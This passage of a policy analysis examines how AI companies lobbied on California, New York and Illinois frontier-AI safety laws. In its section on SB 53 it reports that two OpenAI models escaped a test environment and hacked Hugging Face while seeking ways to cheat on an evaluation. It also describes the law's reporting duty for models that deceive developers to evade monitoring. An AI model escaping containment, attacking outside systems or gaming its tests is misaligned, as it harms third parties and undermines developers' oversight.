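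Wiener, the bill's author, softened it on 15 August 2024, two weeks before the final votes. Calvin listed the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supported the bill. Many of the changes followed a letter that Anthropic (2024) sent to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July.

| Subject | Before August | After August | Anthropic's July request |
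|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it | Count the quality of the safety framework when judging reasonable care |
| Penalties | Possible before any harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat | Before harm, act only against missing or ignored frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophes |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, with a larger board overseeing it | Abolish the division |
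| Lying to the state about safety | Perjury | No new criminal liability | Remove references to perjury |
| Test plans | Specific tests described before training | Specific tests recorded before release | Expect less precision before training |
| Prices | Cloud companies and developers must use uniform price schedules | No such rule | Remove the rule |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Allow 15 days |
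| Cloud companies' checks on large customers | Compulsory | Compulsory | Remove the checks |
| Yearly outside audit | Compulsory | Compulsory, with binding rules for auditors | No request to remove it |

The new standard was easier to meet. Suppose a developer tests a model as thoroughly as its best competitors do and still misses a dangerous ability. The developer might have failed to provide reasonable assurance that the model was safe, but it could argue that it had taken reasonable care.

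The change to penalties mattered more for undercutting. If a developer skipped its tests, released early and won customers, and nothing went wrong for a year, California could have sought a large penalty under the earlier version of the bill. The amended version allowed the state to ask a court to order the developer to comply, but not to fine the developer unless there was harm or an imminent threat.

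Even then, the penalty for a first violation could not exceed 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. If skipping the tests created a 5 percent chance of disaster, the expected penalty would be $500,000, which a frontier developer could easily earn back by releasing two months early. Damages would be a stronger deterrent, since a 5 percent chance of owing $500 million has an expected cost of $25 million. But a company that expected a disaster to bankrupt it would not count the full $25 million.

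The amended SB 1047 was milder on this point than Anthropic's proposal, which would have let the state act against a developer simply for failing to publish a safety framework or for lying about it. Under the final text, a developer that published no framework and caused no harm faced a court order but no civil penalty.

### OpenAI's preference for Congress

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener six days after the amendments. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, supported the aim of developing frontier models safely. But he argued that biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. He also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

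A preference for federal rules fits Altman's testimony, but the federal bills that Kwon said OpenAI supported fit it less clearly. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's testing centre. Another would have given researchers access to computing power, and a third would have funded AI education. None would have required developers to get a licence for a model or to test one.

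Kwon also cited President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the federal government, so OpenAI was not rejecting every binding duty. But a president can revoke an executive order without Congress, and President Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

Wiener replied that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although Kwon named the safety frameworks and the new board, he objected to California being in charge of them, which no amendment could have changed. OpenAI dropped that objection in practice when it later endorsed the Illinois bill. The company may have given up on Congress by then, or it may have found the Illinois duties easier to accept than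 liability for disasters.

### Google, Meta and Musk

Google warned legislators that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). ThePrint attributes a similar warning to Meta. Google's complaint is too general to give legislators anything to amend, though its full letter may have been more specific. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had written in 2023 that AI was too important not to regulate, but he also wanted governments to regulate it well, so he could oppose SB 1047 without contradicting himself.

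In a June letter to Wiener, Meta privacy executive Rob Sherman criticized SB 1047 for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and for placing unrealistic duties on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, argued that developers would stop releasing weights if they feared being held responsible for what others did with them.

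The August amendments partly met this objection. Anyone who adapted a covered model using enough computing power, at a cost of more than $10 million, would become responsible for the new version. The original developer would be responsible only for harms that its own model had caused or materially enabled, and would have to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. But Meta would still have had to consider cheaper alterations, and removing a model's safeguards usually costs far less than $10 million.

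Meta's state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had already called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix", and the company declined to discuss the amendments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Meta's opposition was more consistent than OpenAI's, because Meta had never asked for licences or compulsory tests before release.

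The Markup also mentions a lengthy letter from Microsoft in its account of the industry's opposition to SB 1047. The licences proposed in Microsoft's 2023 blueprint would have been stricter than the bill's requirements, and the blueprint's "safety brakes" resembled the bill's shutdown duty. Microsoft may still have had a good reason to object to the rest of the bill.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, three months before the August amendments, all these companies had promised to publish safety frameworks. The 16 signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SB 1047 would have made that promise a legal duty. Wiener told legislators this was necessary because "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five ..." or what profit pressures they would face. This is very close to the companies' own argument for common rules. They could reasonably object that the bill also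 contained audits, liability and rules for cloud companies, which they had not promised. But if they had mainly wanted everyone to keep the Seoul commitments, they could have asked for a narrower bill, as Anthropic did.

Elon Musk supported the bill two days before the Assembly voted. Ghaffary (2024) reported that he called it a "tough call" but thought California should probably pass the bill. His support was consistent with his years of calling for AI regulation, and the bill would have covered xAI once it trained a large enough model. He was also in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, which gave him another possible motive. xAI was barely a year old and behind its competitors, so it is hard to tell whether he expected the bill to burden xAI more than them.

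### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic said in a July letter that it did not support SB 1047 in its current form. Hank Dempsey, who ran its state and local policy, promised support if legislators made all of the company's changes and said it might or might not support the bill if they made only some. Anthropic's proposal required developers of the most expensive models to publish a safety framework but let them decide what it contained. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider whether defects in the framework had contributed to it, and the developer could share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

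Dempsey's main reason was that AI safety was too new for detailed rules. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own framework and still found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. State officials with no experience building frontier models could easily require the wrong tests.

This is hard to reconcile with Amodei's request to the Senate a year earlier for mandatory safety tests before release. SB 1047 included such tests, but Anthropic now wanted the state to let each developer decide what they covered. In its July letter, Anthropic cited the same testimony as evidence of the risks but did not explain why it had become more cautious about the remedy.

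Anthropic (2024) wrote again on 21 August, the same day as OpenAI, this time to Governor Newsom. Amodei signed this letter himself. He thought the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's version, and wrote that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. He still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the breadth of the whistleblower protections.

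Anthropic had wanted the bill's whistleblower protections to cover only employees who reported false statements or breaches of a company's safety framework. The bill also protected people who reported a dangerous model even if the company had broken no rule. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, told The Markup that a law like SB 1047 would have prevented or exposed a breach of safety procedures in 2022, when Microsoft released an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval. Anthropic's narrower version would probably have covered that case if the procedures had been part of the framework, but it would not have covered an employee who thought the framework itself was too weak.

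Amodei and Kwon agreed that the federal government was, in theory, best placed to handle national security risks. But Amodei doubted that Congress would act in time, since he expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years. More than two years later, Congress has still not passed a law on frontier models. So Amodei's judgement that a state should act was better founded than Kwon's advice to wait for a federal framework.

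Amodei also wrote in the letter that stricter rules might make sense in as little as two to three years, once the industry had established best practices, and named aerospace and cars as industries where such rules work. Twenty-two months later, he proposed regulating AI like aircraft. The timing supports his claim that he was waiting for the science to mature.

Little in either letter suggests that Anthropic wanted to burden smaller rivals. It asked for a state agency to be able to raise the bill's computing threshold, which would have reduced the number of companies covered. It also wanted developers who made modest changes to someone else's model to be exempt. Amodei wrote that a company which "invests heavily in safety" thought it important to encourage the same attitude across the industry. But he seems to have had in mind other large developers, some of which had no safety framework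 or only a vague one.

### Newsom's veto

The Senate passed the final bill by 29 votes to 9 (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*). Newsom (2024) vetoed it a month later. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and worried about holding back innovation. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, not by how people used them. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous.

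This is close to OpenAI's argument in Brussels two years earlier that the EU should judge an AI system by its use. But Newsom rejected the main argument in OpenAI's letter. He disagreed with people who thought California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted" if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's objection to the threshold also conflicted with the industry's complaints about startups. SB 1047 spared nearly all startups because it covered only very expensive models, so a bill that covered small but dangerous models would have applied to more startups. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. He may have changed his mind about thresholds, but it seems more likely that he disliked what SB 1047 required of companies above the threshold.

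### Amodei's account of the negotiations

In December 2026, Amodei described his part in the fight over SB 1047 in a long reply to a critic of Anthropic's policy work. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) published a full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？*. He wrote that Anthropic had quickly concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company became neutral or supportive. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large, and the companies that did disliked the bill far more than most legislation.

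He therefore looked for a compromise. For several weeks he spent many hours a day reading the bill, talking to other companies and studying how other industries' laws had worked. He drafted several alternative designs, discussed them with the bill's backers and worked with Anthropic's lawyers to turn one into formal amendments. He also tried to get the other companies to soften their opposition and thinks he nearly succeeded, but they found even the amended bill too strict. He didn't think Anthropic could give up more and still have a bill worth supporting.

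Some advocates saw this as a company weakening a safety bill. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, noted that legislators had followed Anthropic's recommendation to loosen legal liability, although it thought the bill's basic framework had survived. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reports that critics thought the changes technology companies requested undermined the bill. Opponents of SB 1047 weren't satisfied either. Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source developers.

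The letters and the bill confirm some of Amodei's account, but other parts depend on his word.

| What Amodei says | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| Anthropic designed an alternative to the original bill | The July letter contains the design |
| Legislators accepted part of it | The amended bill contains several of the changes, and Wiener credited Anthropic |
| Anthropic gave the final bill cautious support | The August letter finds likely net benefits, but never asks Newsom to sign |
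| He personally drafted the alternatives and wrote most of the July letter | His word; Dempsey signed the letter |
| He nearly persuaded other companies to soften their opposition | His word; OpenAI opposed the amended bill in writing |
| He expected a veto unless a large company became neutral | His word about what he thought at the time; no large company is known to have become neutral, and Newsom vetoed the bill |
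| He phoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position | His word |
| An investor threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill | His word |

The advocates are right that Anthropic weakened the text. Without its letter, the bill might still have let California fine a developer before anyone was hurt. This did harm only if the stronger bill could have become law, and the veto supports Amodei on that point, since a governor who rejected the milder version was very unlikely to have signed the stricter one. But no one can know whether a large company's neutrality would have changed Newsom's mind, and the concessions didn't win over OpenAI, Google or Meta.

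Amodei could also have done more for the bill he had helped to shape. By his own account, he thought Newsom would probably veto it, yet his letter to Newsom spent about as much space on the bill's faults as on its merits. An honest assessment may have been more persuasive than a simple endorsement, but it also made it easy for Newsom to veto the bill without appearing to overrule the company best known for worrying about AI safety.

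Amodei now thinks the safety advocates unintentionally helped create the coalition that fought AI regulation in 2025 and 2026, by pushing too strong a bill and making it a partisan cause on social media. He raised a similar worry in August 2024, when he wrote to Newsom that burdensome or illogical rules could discredit the whole effort to prevent catastrophes, and that the bill's backers had underrated this problem until very late. But the largest companies and their investors had strong reasons of their own to organise against regulation, and might have done so even after a milder bill.

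## State transparency laws: SB 53, New York and Illinois

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend an alternative. In June 2025 they proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would choose and disclose their own safety practices and the government would check their claims. A few weeks later Wiener proposed amending his bill SB 53 to require more transparency from frontier developers and to protect whistleblowers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53 is a fairer test of the companies' consistency than SB 1047 was, because the companies could no longer object to detailed technical rules or liability for disasters.

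### What SB 53 requires

Most of the duties apply to large frontier developers, which are above both the computing and revenue thresholds. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists ten subjects that these developers' published safety frameworks must cover. They include how a developer decides whether a model's abilities are dangerous, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft, as well as the risks of using its own models inside the company.

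The frameworks cover only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as risks that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

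The other main duties are:

- **Transparency reports.** When a large developer releases a new model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers give only basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses.
- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
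- **Whistleblower protection.** A developer may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel.
- **Honesty.** A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the bill excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

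According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the bill creates no new liability for harm that a model causes.

### What legislators cut

The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. These were the main changes after the committee first approved it:

| Subject | Earlier version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
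| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Some counted even if nobody was harmed | Most count only if they cause harm |
| Risk assessments for models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Changing which developers the law covers | Attorney general could do it by regulation | A state department can only make recommendations to legislators |
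| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |

The smaller penalty may matter less than it seems. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about 53 minutes and $10 million in under nine hours. Neither sum would deter a company that expected to gain months of sales by breaking the law, though bad publicity might.

The change to incident reports was more serious. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if it leads to death, injury or a catastrophe. The only incident that developers must report even if it causes no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

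In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The models were reportedly looking for information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation. OpenAI disclosed the attack, but SB 53 would not have required it to do so unless someone was injured or the models' behaviour met the law's narrow test for deception.

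When a developer does have to file an incident report, the public can't see it, because California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised summaries of them. Engineers choosing an employer and customers choosing a supplier won't learn from these summaries which company had an accident. This makes safer companies less likely to be rewarded in the "Race to the Top" that Amodei describes.

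The summaries of internal risk assessments, which developers normally send to the state every three months, are also confidential. This is reasonable for security, since a detailed account of what an unreleased model can do might help an attacker. But Amodei and OpenAI now say that some of the greatest dangers come from models that developers use internally to build newer ones. The public can read a company's general plan for handling those dangers, but not what its assessments found.

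### The companies' positions in 2025

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the date of the amended text, and was the only frontier developer the committee named as a supporter. Anthropic was worried about the computing threshold, and it also wanted the law improved later so that developers would disclose more about their tests and regulators could update the rules. Letting regulators update the rules would have restored some of the flexibility that legislators had just removed, but Anthropic didn't ask them to put the audits back.

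Some safety advocates have since accused Anthropic of supporting a watered-down law. Amodei rejected this in the December 2026 post that 凤凰网 translated, writing that Anthropic had earlier produced a stronger draft, which became one of the sources for the bill, and that Wiener then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. Outsiders could check the first claim if Anthropic published its draft. The second is consistent with a Politico report, cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *California enacts 1st US law requiring AI safety disclosures*, that OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill. But the cuts that made SB 53 tolerable to those companies also made it more acceptable to Newsom, who might have signed it even if they had objected.

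Four weeks before Anthropic's endorsement, OpenAI sent Newsom a letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). OpenAI proposed that California treat developers as compliant with its rules if they signed the EU's code of practice or made a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to both, so it could have met California's requirements with little or no further work.

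The EU's code contains detailed duties and helps companies comply with a binding law. A federal agreement could contain almost anything, so a developer could have chosen the weaker of these alternatives. Either way, Californians would have lost the bill's main benefit, which is public access to safety plans. Wiener's office noted that developers give their plans to European officials privately, whereas SB 53 makes them publish theirs, although in less detail.

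Lehane's point about federal expertise has some merit, and preparing the same report twice does not improve safety. He also asked California to exempt smaller developers from rules that larger companies could more easily afford to follow, a request that a company hoping to burden small rivals would not have made.

California, New York and Illinois later accepted a narrower version of his idea. In all three states, developers can meet certain duties by following a federal standard if its requirements are substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). This prevents duplication without letting a company replace a law with a weaker agreement, so it should satisfy companies that objected only to duplication.

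Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53, while Politico reports that it didn't publicly oppose the bill. Both can be true, because OpenAI's letter never mentioned SB 53 by name but proposed changes that would have left the bill with little effect on the company.

After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI said it was "pleased" that California had created a path toward harmonization with the federal government, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta called the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. Meta could more plausibly claim to be consistent than OpenAI, because it had objected to SB 1047's undeveloped standards and effect on open models, and SB 53 prescribed no standards and did not restrict the release of model weights. Even so, Tech Policy Press described the industry's reaction as mixed.

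Google's position is harder to establish because the committee's summary doesn't list the company as a supporter or an opponent. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, to which both Google and Meta belonged, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, as did TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. Google could have distanced itself from the opposition by endorsing the bill, as Anthropic did.

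### Making existing practice compulsory

The obvious objection to Anthropic's endorsement is that the company gave up little by supporting SB 53, since it already did most of what the bill required. A company of its size can easily handle the few new procedures, such as regular summaries for the state.

Anthropic did give up some freedom, though, because SB 53 made it illegal for a developer to ignore its own framework, which had previously meant only breaking a promise. The law also protects safety staff who report violations. A company that expected to abandon its promises quietly would have had a reason to oppose the bill, even if keeping them cost very little at the time.

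SB 53 also makes it more awkward for large developers to abandon their safety commitments openly. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. But the law doesn't stop the developer from using the change to undercut its rivals. For example, it could drop a two-month test on 1 March, release its model the next day and publish its justification at the end of the month. By then, it may have won several of its rivals' customers.

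The disclosures could still lead to stronger rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the free-market think tank AEI, called mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) described SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, not as the final law. On this view, legislators who don't yet know which tests to require can learn from what companies publish.

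How much they learn will depend partly on officials. *Trust but Verify* lists how detailed the frameworks should be as one of the main choices California still faces. If the state accepts a few vague pages, neither legislators nor competitors will be able to tell careful developers from careless ones. California will also have trouble finding experts with no connection to the companies. Ziosi notes that two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since joined frontier developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also helped lead Newsom's expert group, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball went to OpenAI.

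### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have done more than SB 53 to stop undercutting. It covered developers that spent at least $100 million on training. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, they would have had to take "appropriate" precautions against "unreasonable" risks that their models would cause a disaster killing more than 100 people or doing over $1 billion in damage. The state could have sued a developer whose precautions were inadequate, even if it had faithfully followed its own framework. The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed certain risks and, according to the Carnegie Endowment, required companies to report safety incidents to the public.

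Many laws use words like "unreasonable" because no legislature can list every precaution in advance, but a company could reasonably complain that it would not know what the word meant until a court ruled on it. LawAI defended the bill by arguing that if laws like this failed, the likely result was "worse law or no law at all".

Governor Hochul and New York legislators softened the state's bill before it became law, replacing the duty to prevent unreasonable risks with requirements much like California's. According to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, New York had also passed an audit requirement but "quietly stripped" it after months of negotiations in which industry had a heavy influence. Calvin said OpenAI had pressed Hochul to bring the act into line with SB 53.

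New York's final RAISE Act is close to SB 53 but not identical. It adds an office to oversee frontier developers (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026) and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) called these differences meaningful but minor and thought the convergence mattered more.

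Matching laws help companies that say they want common rules, because a developer can use one set of procedures in both states. The laws could also have matched if New York had persuaded California to adopt the stricter duty, but OpenAI wanted them to match at the lower level. This is awkward for a company worried about careless rivals, because the duty that New York dropped would have applied to those rivals too.

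### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 restored an audit requirement that California and New York had left out. Every year, a large developer must have an independent auditor check whether it follows its own safety framework. The law otherwise resembles its predecessors, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions and enforcement in all three states as nearly identical. In each state, only the attorney general can enforce the law, so private citizens can't sue under it.

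An audit can catch undercutting that disclosure misses. If a developer promises eight weeks of tests and stops after five because a competitor is about to release a model, its published report may not reveal this, but an auditor with access to the test records could. A developer with an undemanding framework would still pass, though, and companies might write vaguer frameworks to make their audits easier.

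The audits don't begin until 2028. MultiState thinks the delay will give auditors time to build the expertise they need, since few people outside the leading companies have tested frontier models.

Accounts of the industry's position on SB 315 differ because Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology lobby against it. The NYU Stern Center described that lobby as fierce, while Beecher Local's headline was *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026). The House passed the bill unanimously and the Senate nearly so, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, also had to answer a threat from President Trump, whose administration opposes state regulation of frontier AI. "We're pretty independent," she told the Associated Press, in a story carried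 by Fortune (2026).

Supporting SB 315 is better evidence of consistency than accepting SB 53, because the audits were a new expense that the companies had already avoided in two states. The size of the vote weakens this evidence a little, since a company that expects a bill to pass may endorse it to stay on good terms with legislators. But other technology companies were lobbying hard against the audits, and the support of two leading developers made it harder to argue that the requirement was unworkable.

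OpenAI reportedly also backed SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability, which, if true, would weaken the favourable reading of its support for audits. For example, if a disaster would cost a developer $500 million in damages, and the chance of one is 1 percent for a careful developer and 5 percent for a careless one, removing the liability would save the careful developer $5 million on average and the careless one $25 million. The change would therefore favour the company that is undercutting the other. A bill could reduce this problem by protecting only developers that met a demanding safety standard, but not if they could qualify just by publishing a framework, which would cost them almost nothing.

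### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

In 2025, OpenAI leaned toward a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that such proposals showed how seriously Congress was taking the issue, and that OpenAI would "take direction from Congress". A year later, the company was helping states write their laws. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) called this a 180-degree change.

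OpenAI went furthest on 21 August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI wants developers to be required to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. These rules would fill much of the gap that legislators left when they limited incident reports to cases of actual harm.

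When Lehane endorsed four more California bills in September, he said OpenAI wanted binding rules because AI was becoming more capable. The details of the company's August request support this explanation, since a company that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for something vaguer and less demanding. OpenAI asked for a law on monitoring models in test environments a month after its own models had broken out of one. It also said that its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some internal work until it had better security.

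But OpenAI had started to change its position before the Hugging Face attack. It was already backing the Illinois bill when legislators passed it in May. Its stated aim then was for matching state laws to add up to a national standard, a strategy Lehane called "reverse federalism". By then Congress had failed to stop the states, two large states had passed laws, and a third was about to pass one almost unanimously. OpenAI had little to gain by continuing to oppose these laws and could influence their contents by helping.

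A law on children's use of chatbots supports the same conclusion. Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. It requires companies to provide crisis support, age verification and parental controls, and makes them liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. The harm that prompted the law involved an ordinary 2025 chatbot, so a jump in capability can't explain OpenAI's support. More likely explanations are the public reaction to Raine's death and the chance to shape a law that other states might copy.

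Political pressure therefore probably explains why OpenAI stopped fighting state laws, while the summer's incidents explain what it asked for in August. California's legislative session ended ten days after that request, so the proposed rules were very unlikely to become law in 2026. If a legislator introduces them in 2027, OpenAI's response to the text will be better evidence of its intentions than the August request.

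The request also revived the complaint that such rules burden rivals. OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that requiring such measures would be harder on smaller developers and could create a "moat" around established companies, but that the protections might still be necessary. If legislators keep SB 53's revenue threshold, though, the new duties would fall mainly on OpenAI's large competitors, the companies most able to undercut it.

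Anthropic negotiated its way out of the requirements of Adam's Law on the ground that it doesn't allow users under 18, according to Forlini's account, which relies partly on an OpenAI spokesperson. The argument is reasonable if Anthropic keeps minors off its service. But a company can ban minors in its terms of use without checking anyone's age, and a competitor that openly admits teenagers will pay for safeguards that Anthropic doesn't have to provide. A level playing field would require Anthropic at least to show that its ban works.

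### Anthropic's work in other states

In his December post, Amodei described SB 53 as the start of a longer campaign. He wrote that its passage allowed Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also credited the company with a key role in Illinois, whose law he considers the strongest in the country.

The Illinois claim has the most support. SB 315 is clearly stronger than SB 53, and Anthropic stayed out of the campaign against it. It is harder to judge whether Anthropic's role was "key", because OpenAI also backed the bill and hardly any legislators voted against it.

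There are no results to cite for the other five states. In October 2026, AEI listed only California, New York and Illinois as having enacted laws of this kind. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists a Massachusetts bill that would require safety frameworks, so legislators there at least considered one. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had advanced these bills, not that they had passed, and most bills fail for reasons no single company controls. Anthropic could make the claim easier to check by publishing a list of the bills it supported, its proposed amendments and its testimony.

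The choice of states is still informative. Republicans govern four of the five, so supporting AI regulation there meant asking them to defy a president of their own party. A company that only wanted to appear to support regulation could have stayed in California, where it had already received credit for SB 53. Amodei believes this work is partly why some government departments have been hostile to Anthropic. Anthropic had other disputes with the administration, so it is hard to know how much the state bills contributed.

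Amodei's claim that Anthropic always regarded SB 53 as a first step also holds up fairly well. In its endorsement, the company called the bill a foundation and listed what should come next. But the list did not include compulsory audits, which he now treats as essential, even though legislators had just removed them from the bill. He says Anthropic pushed for the strongest law that could pass, but in September 2025 it could have endorsed the bill without audits and still said publicly that it wanted them back.

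## What companies asked of Congress

Companies that oppose a state AI bill often say they would rather have one strong federal law, as OpenAI did with SB 1047. A company that means this should ask Congress for duties at least as strict as the state duties it wants to avoid. It should also want those duties to take effect before Congress overrides the state ones.

### A voluntary scheme in return for relief

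In early 2025, the Trump administration invited proposals for a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies work with the government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", for example by letting federal agencies test their models. Companies that took part would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from state laws on the security of frontier models.

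OpenAI's example of such a law was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed more than five months earlier. No state yet had a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, so OpenAI was asking for protection from laws that states might pass later.

The scheme would not have stopped undercutting. A careless developer could have joined, shown officials very little and still escaped state regulation.

OpenAI mainly argued that burdensome state laws would help China catch up, because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Much the same is true of federal laws, so this is an argument against strict American rules in general.

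OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could override state laws. So it wanted Congress to act, but only to remove state duties, not to create federal ones. That December, President Trump said he would override state AI laws by executive order, and the National Law Review pointed out that OpenAI's footnote might already have undermined the legal basis for his plan.

The other companies' requests varied, according to *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025). Google also wanted Congress to override state laws on frontier models, but it would accept federal rules that dealt with particular uses of AI and did not hold developers responsible for misuse. Those conditions would have ruled out a federal version of SB 1047. Anthropic asked for stronger federal bodies to evaluate models for security risks, and Meyer does not mention it asking Congress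 to override state laws. Microsoft had published only a blog post about export controls, and Meta had published nothing.

Meyer noted that OpenAI had loudly called for legislation a year or two earlier, and that most of the leading companies had already promised the Biden administration the kind of testing OpenAI was now offering. OpenAI was therefore offering to continue an existing practice in exchange for a new legal protection.

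### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a LawAI researcher who works on catastrophic risks, wrote that this moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times* that June. He argued that AI was moving too fast for a ten-year ban, which would leave the country with neither state laws nor a national policy. He wanted Congress to require frontier developers to publish their safety policies and test results, and he accepted that such a law could override state laws. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept preemption in exchange for a federal law, and the disclosure law it wanted was fairly mild.

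OpenAI, by contrast, leaned towards the moratorium, and the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging senators to pass it. Altman had told a Senate committee in May that requiring government approval before companies released models would be "disastrous", though two years earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency to license models.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on state AI laws. Some companies had supported it, which is strong evidence against the claim that those companies only wanted a strong federal law. A company that wanted federal duties would have insisted on getting them first, because blocking state laws would have left it with much less reason to help Congress write a federal one.

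Amodei wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had put a lot of resources into fighting each of several further attempts at preemption, mostly in private, according to 凤凰网. Outsiders can't verify the private work, but Anthropic took a political risk by publishing an attack on the moratorium while its largest competitors were reportedly lobbying for it.

### Reverse federalism and its end point

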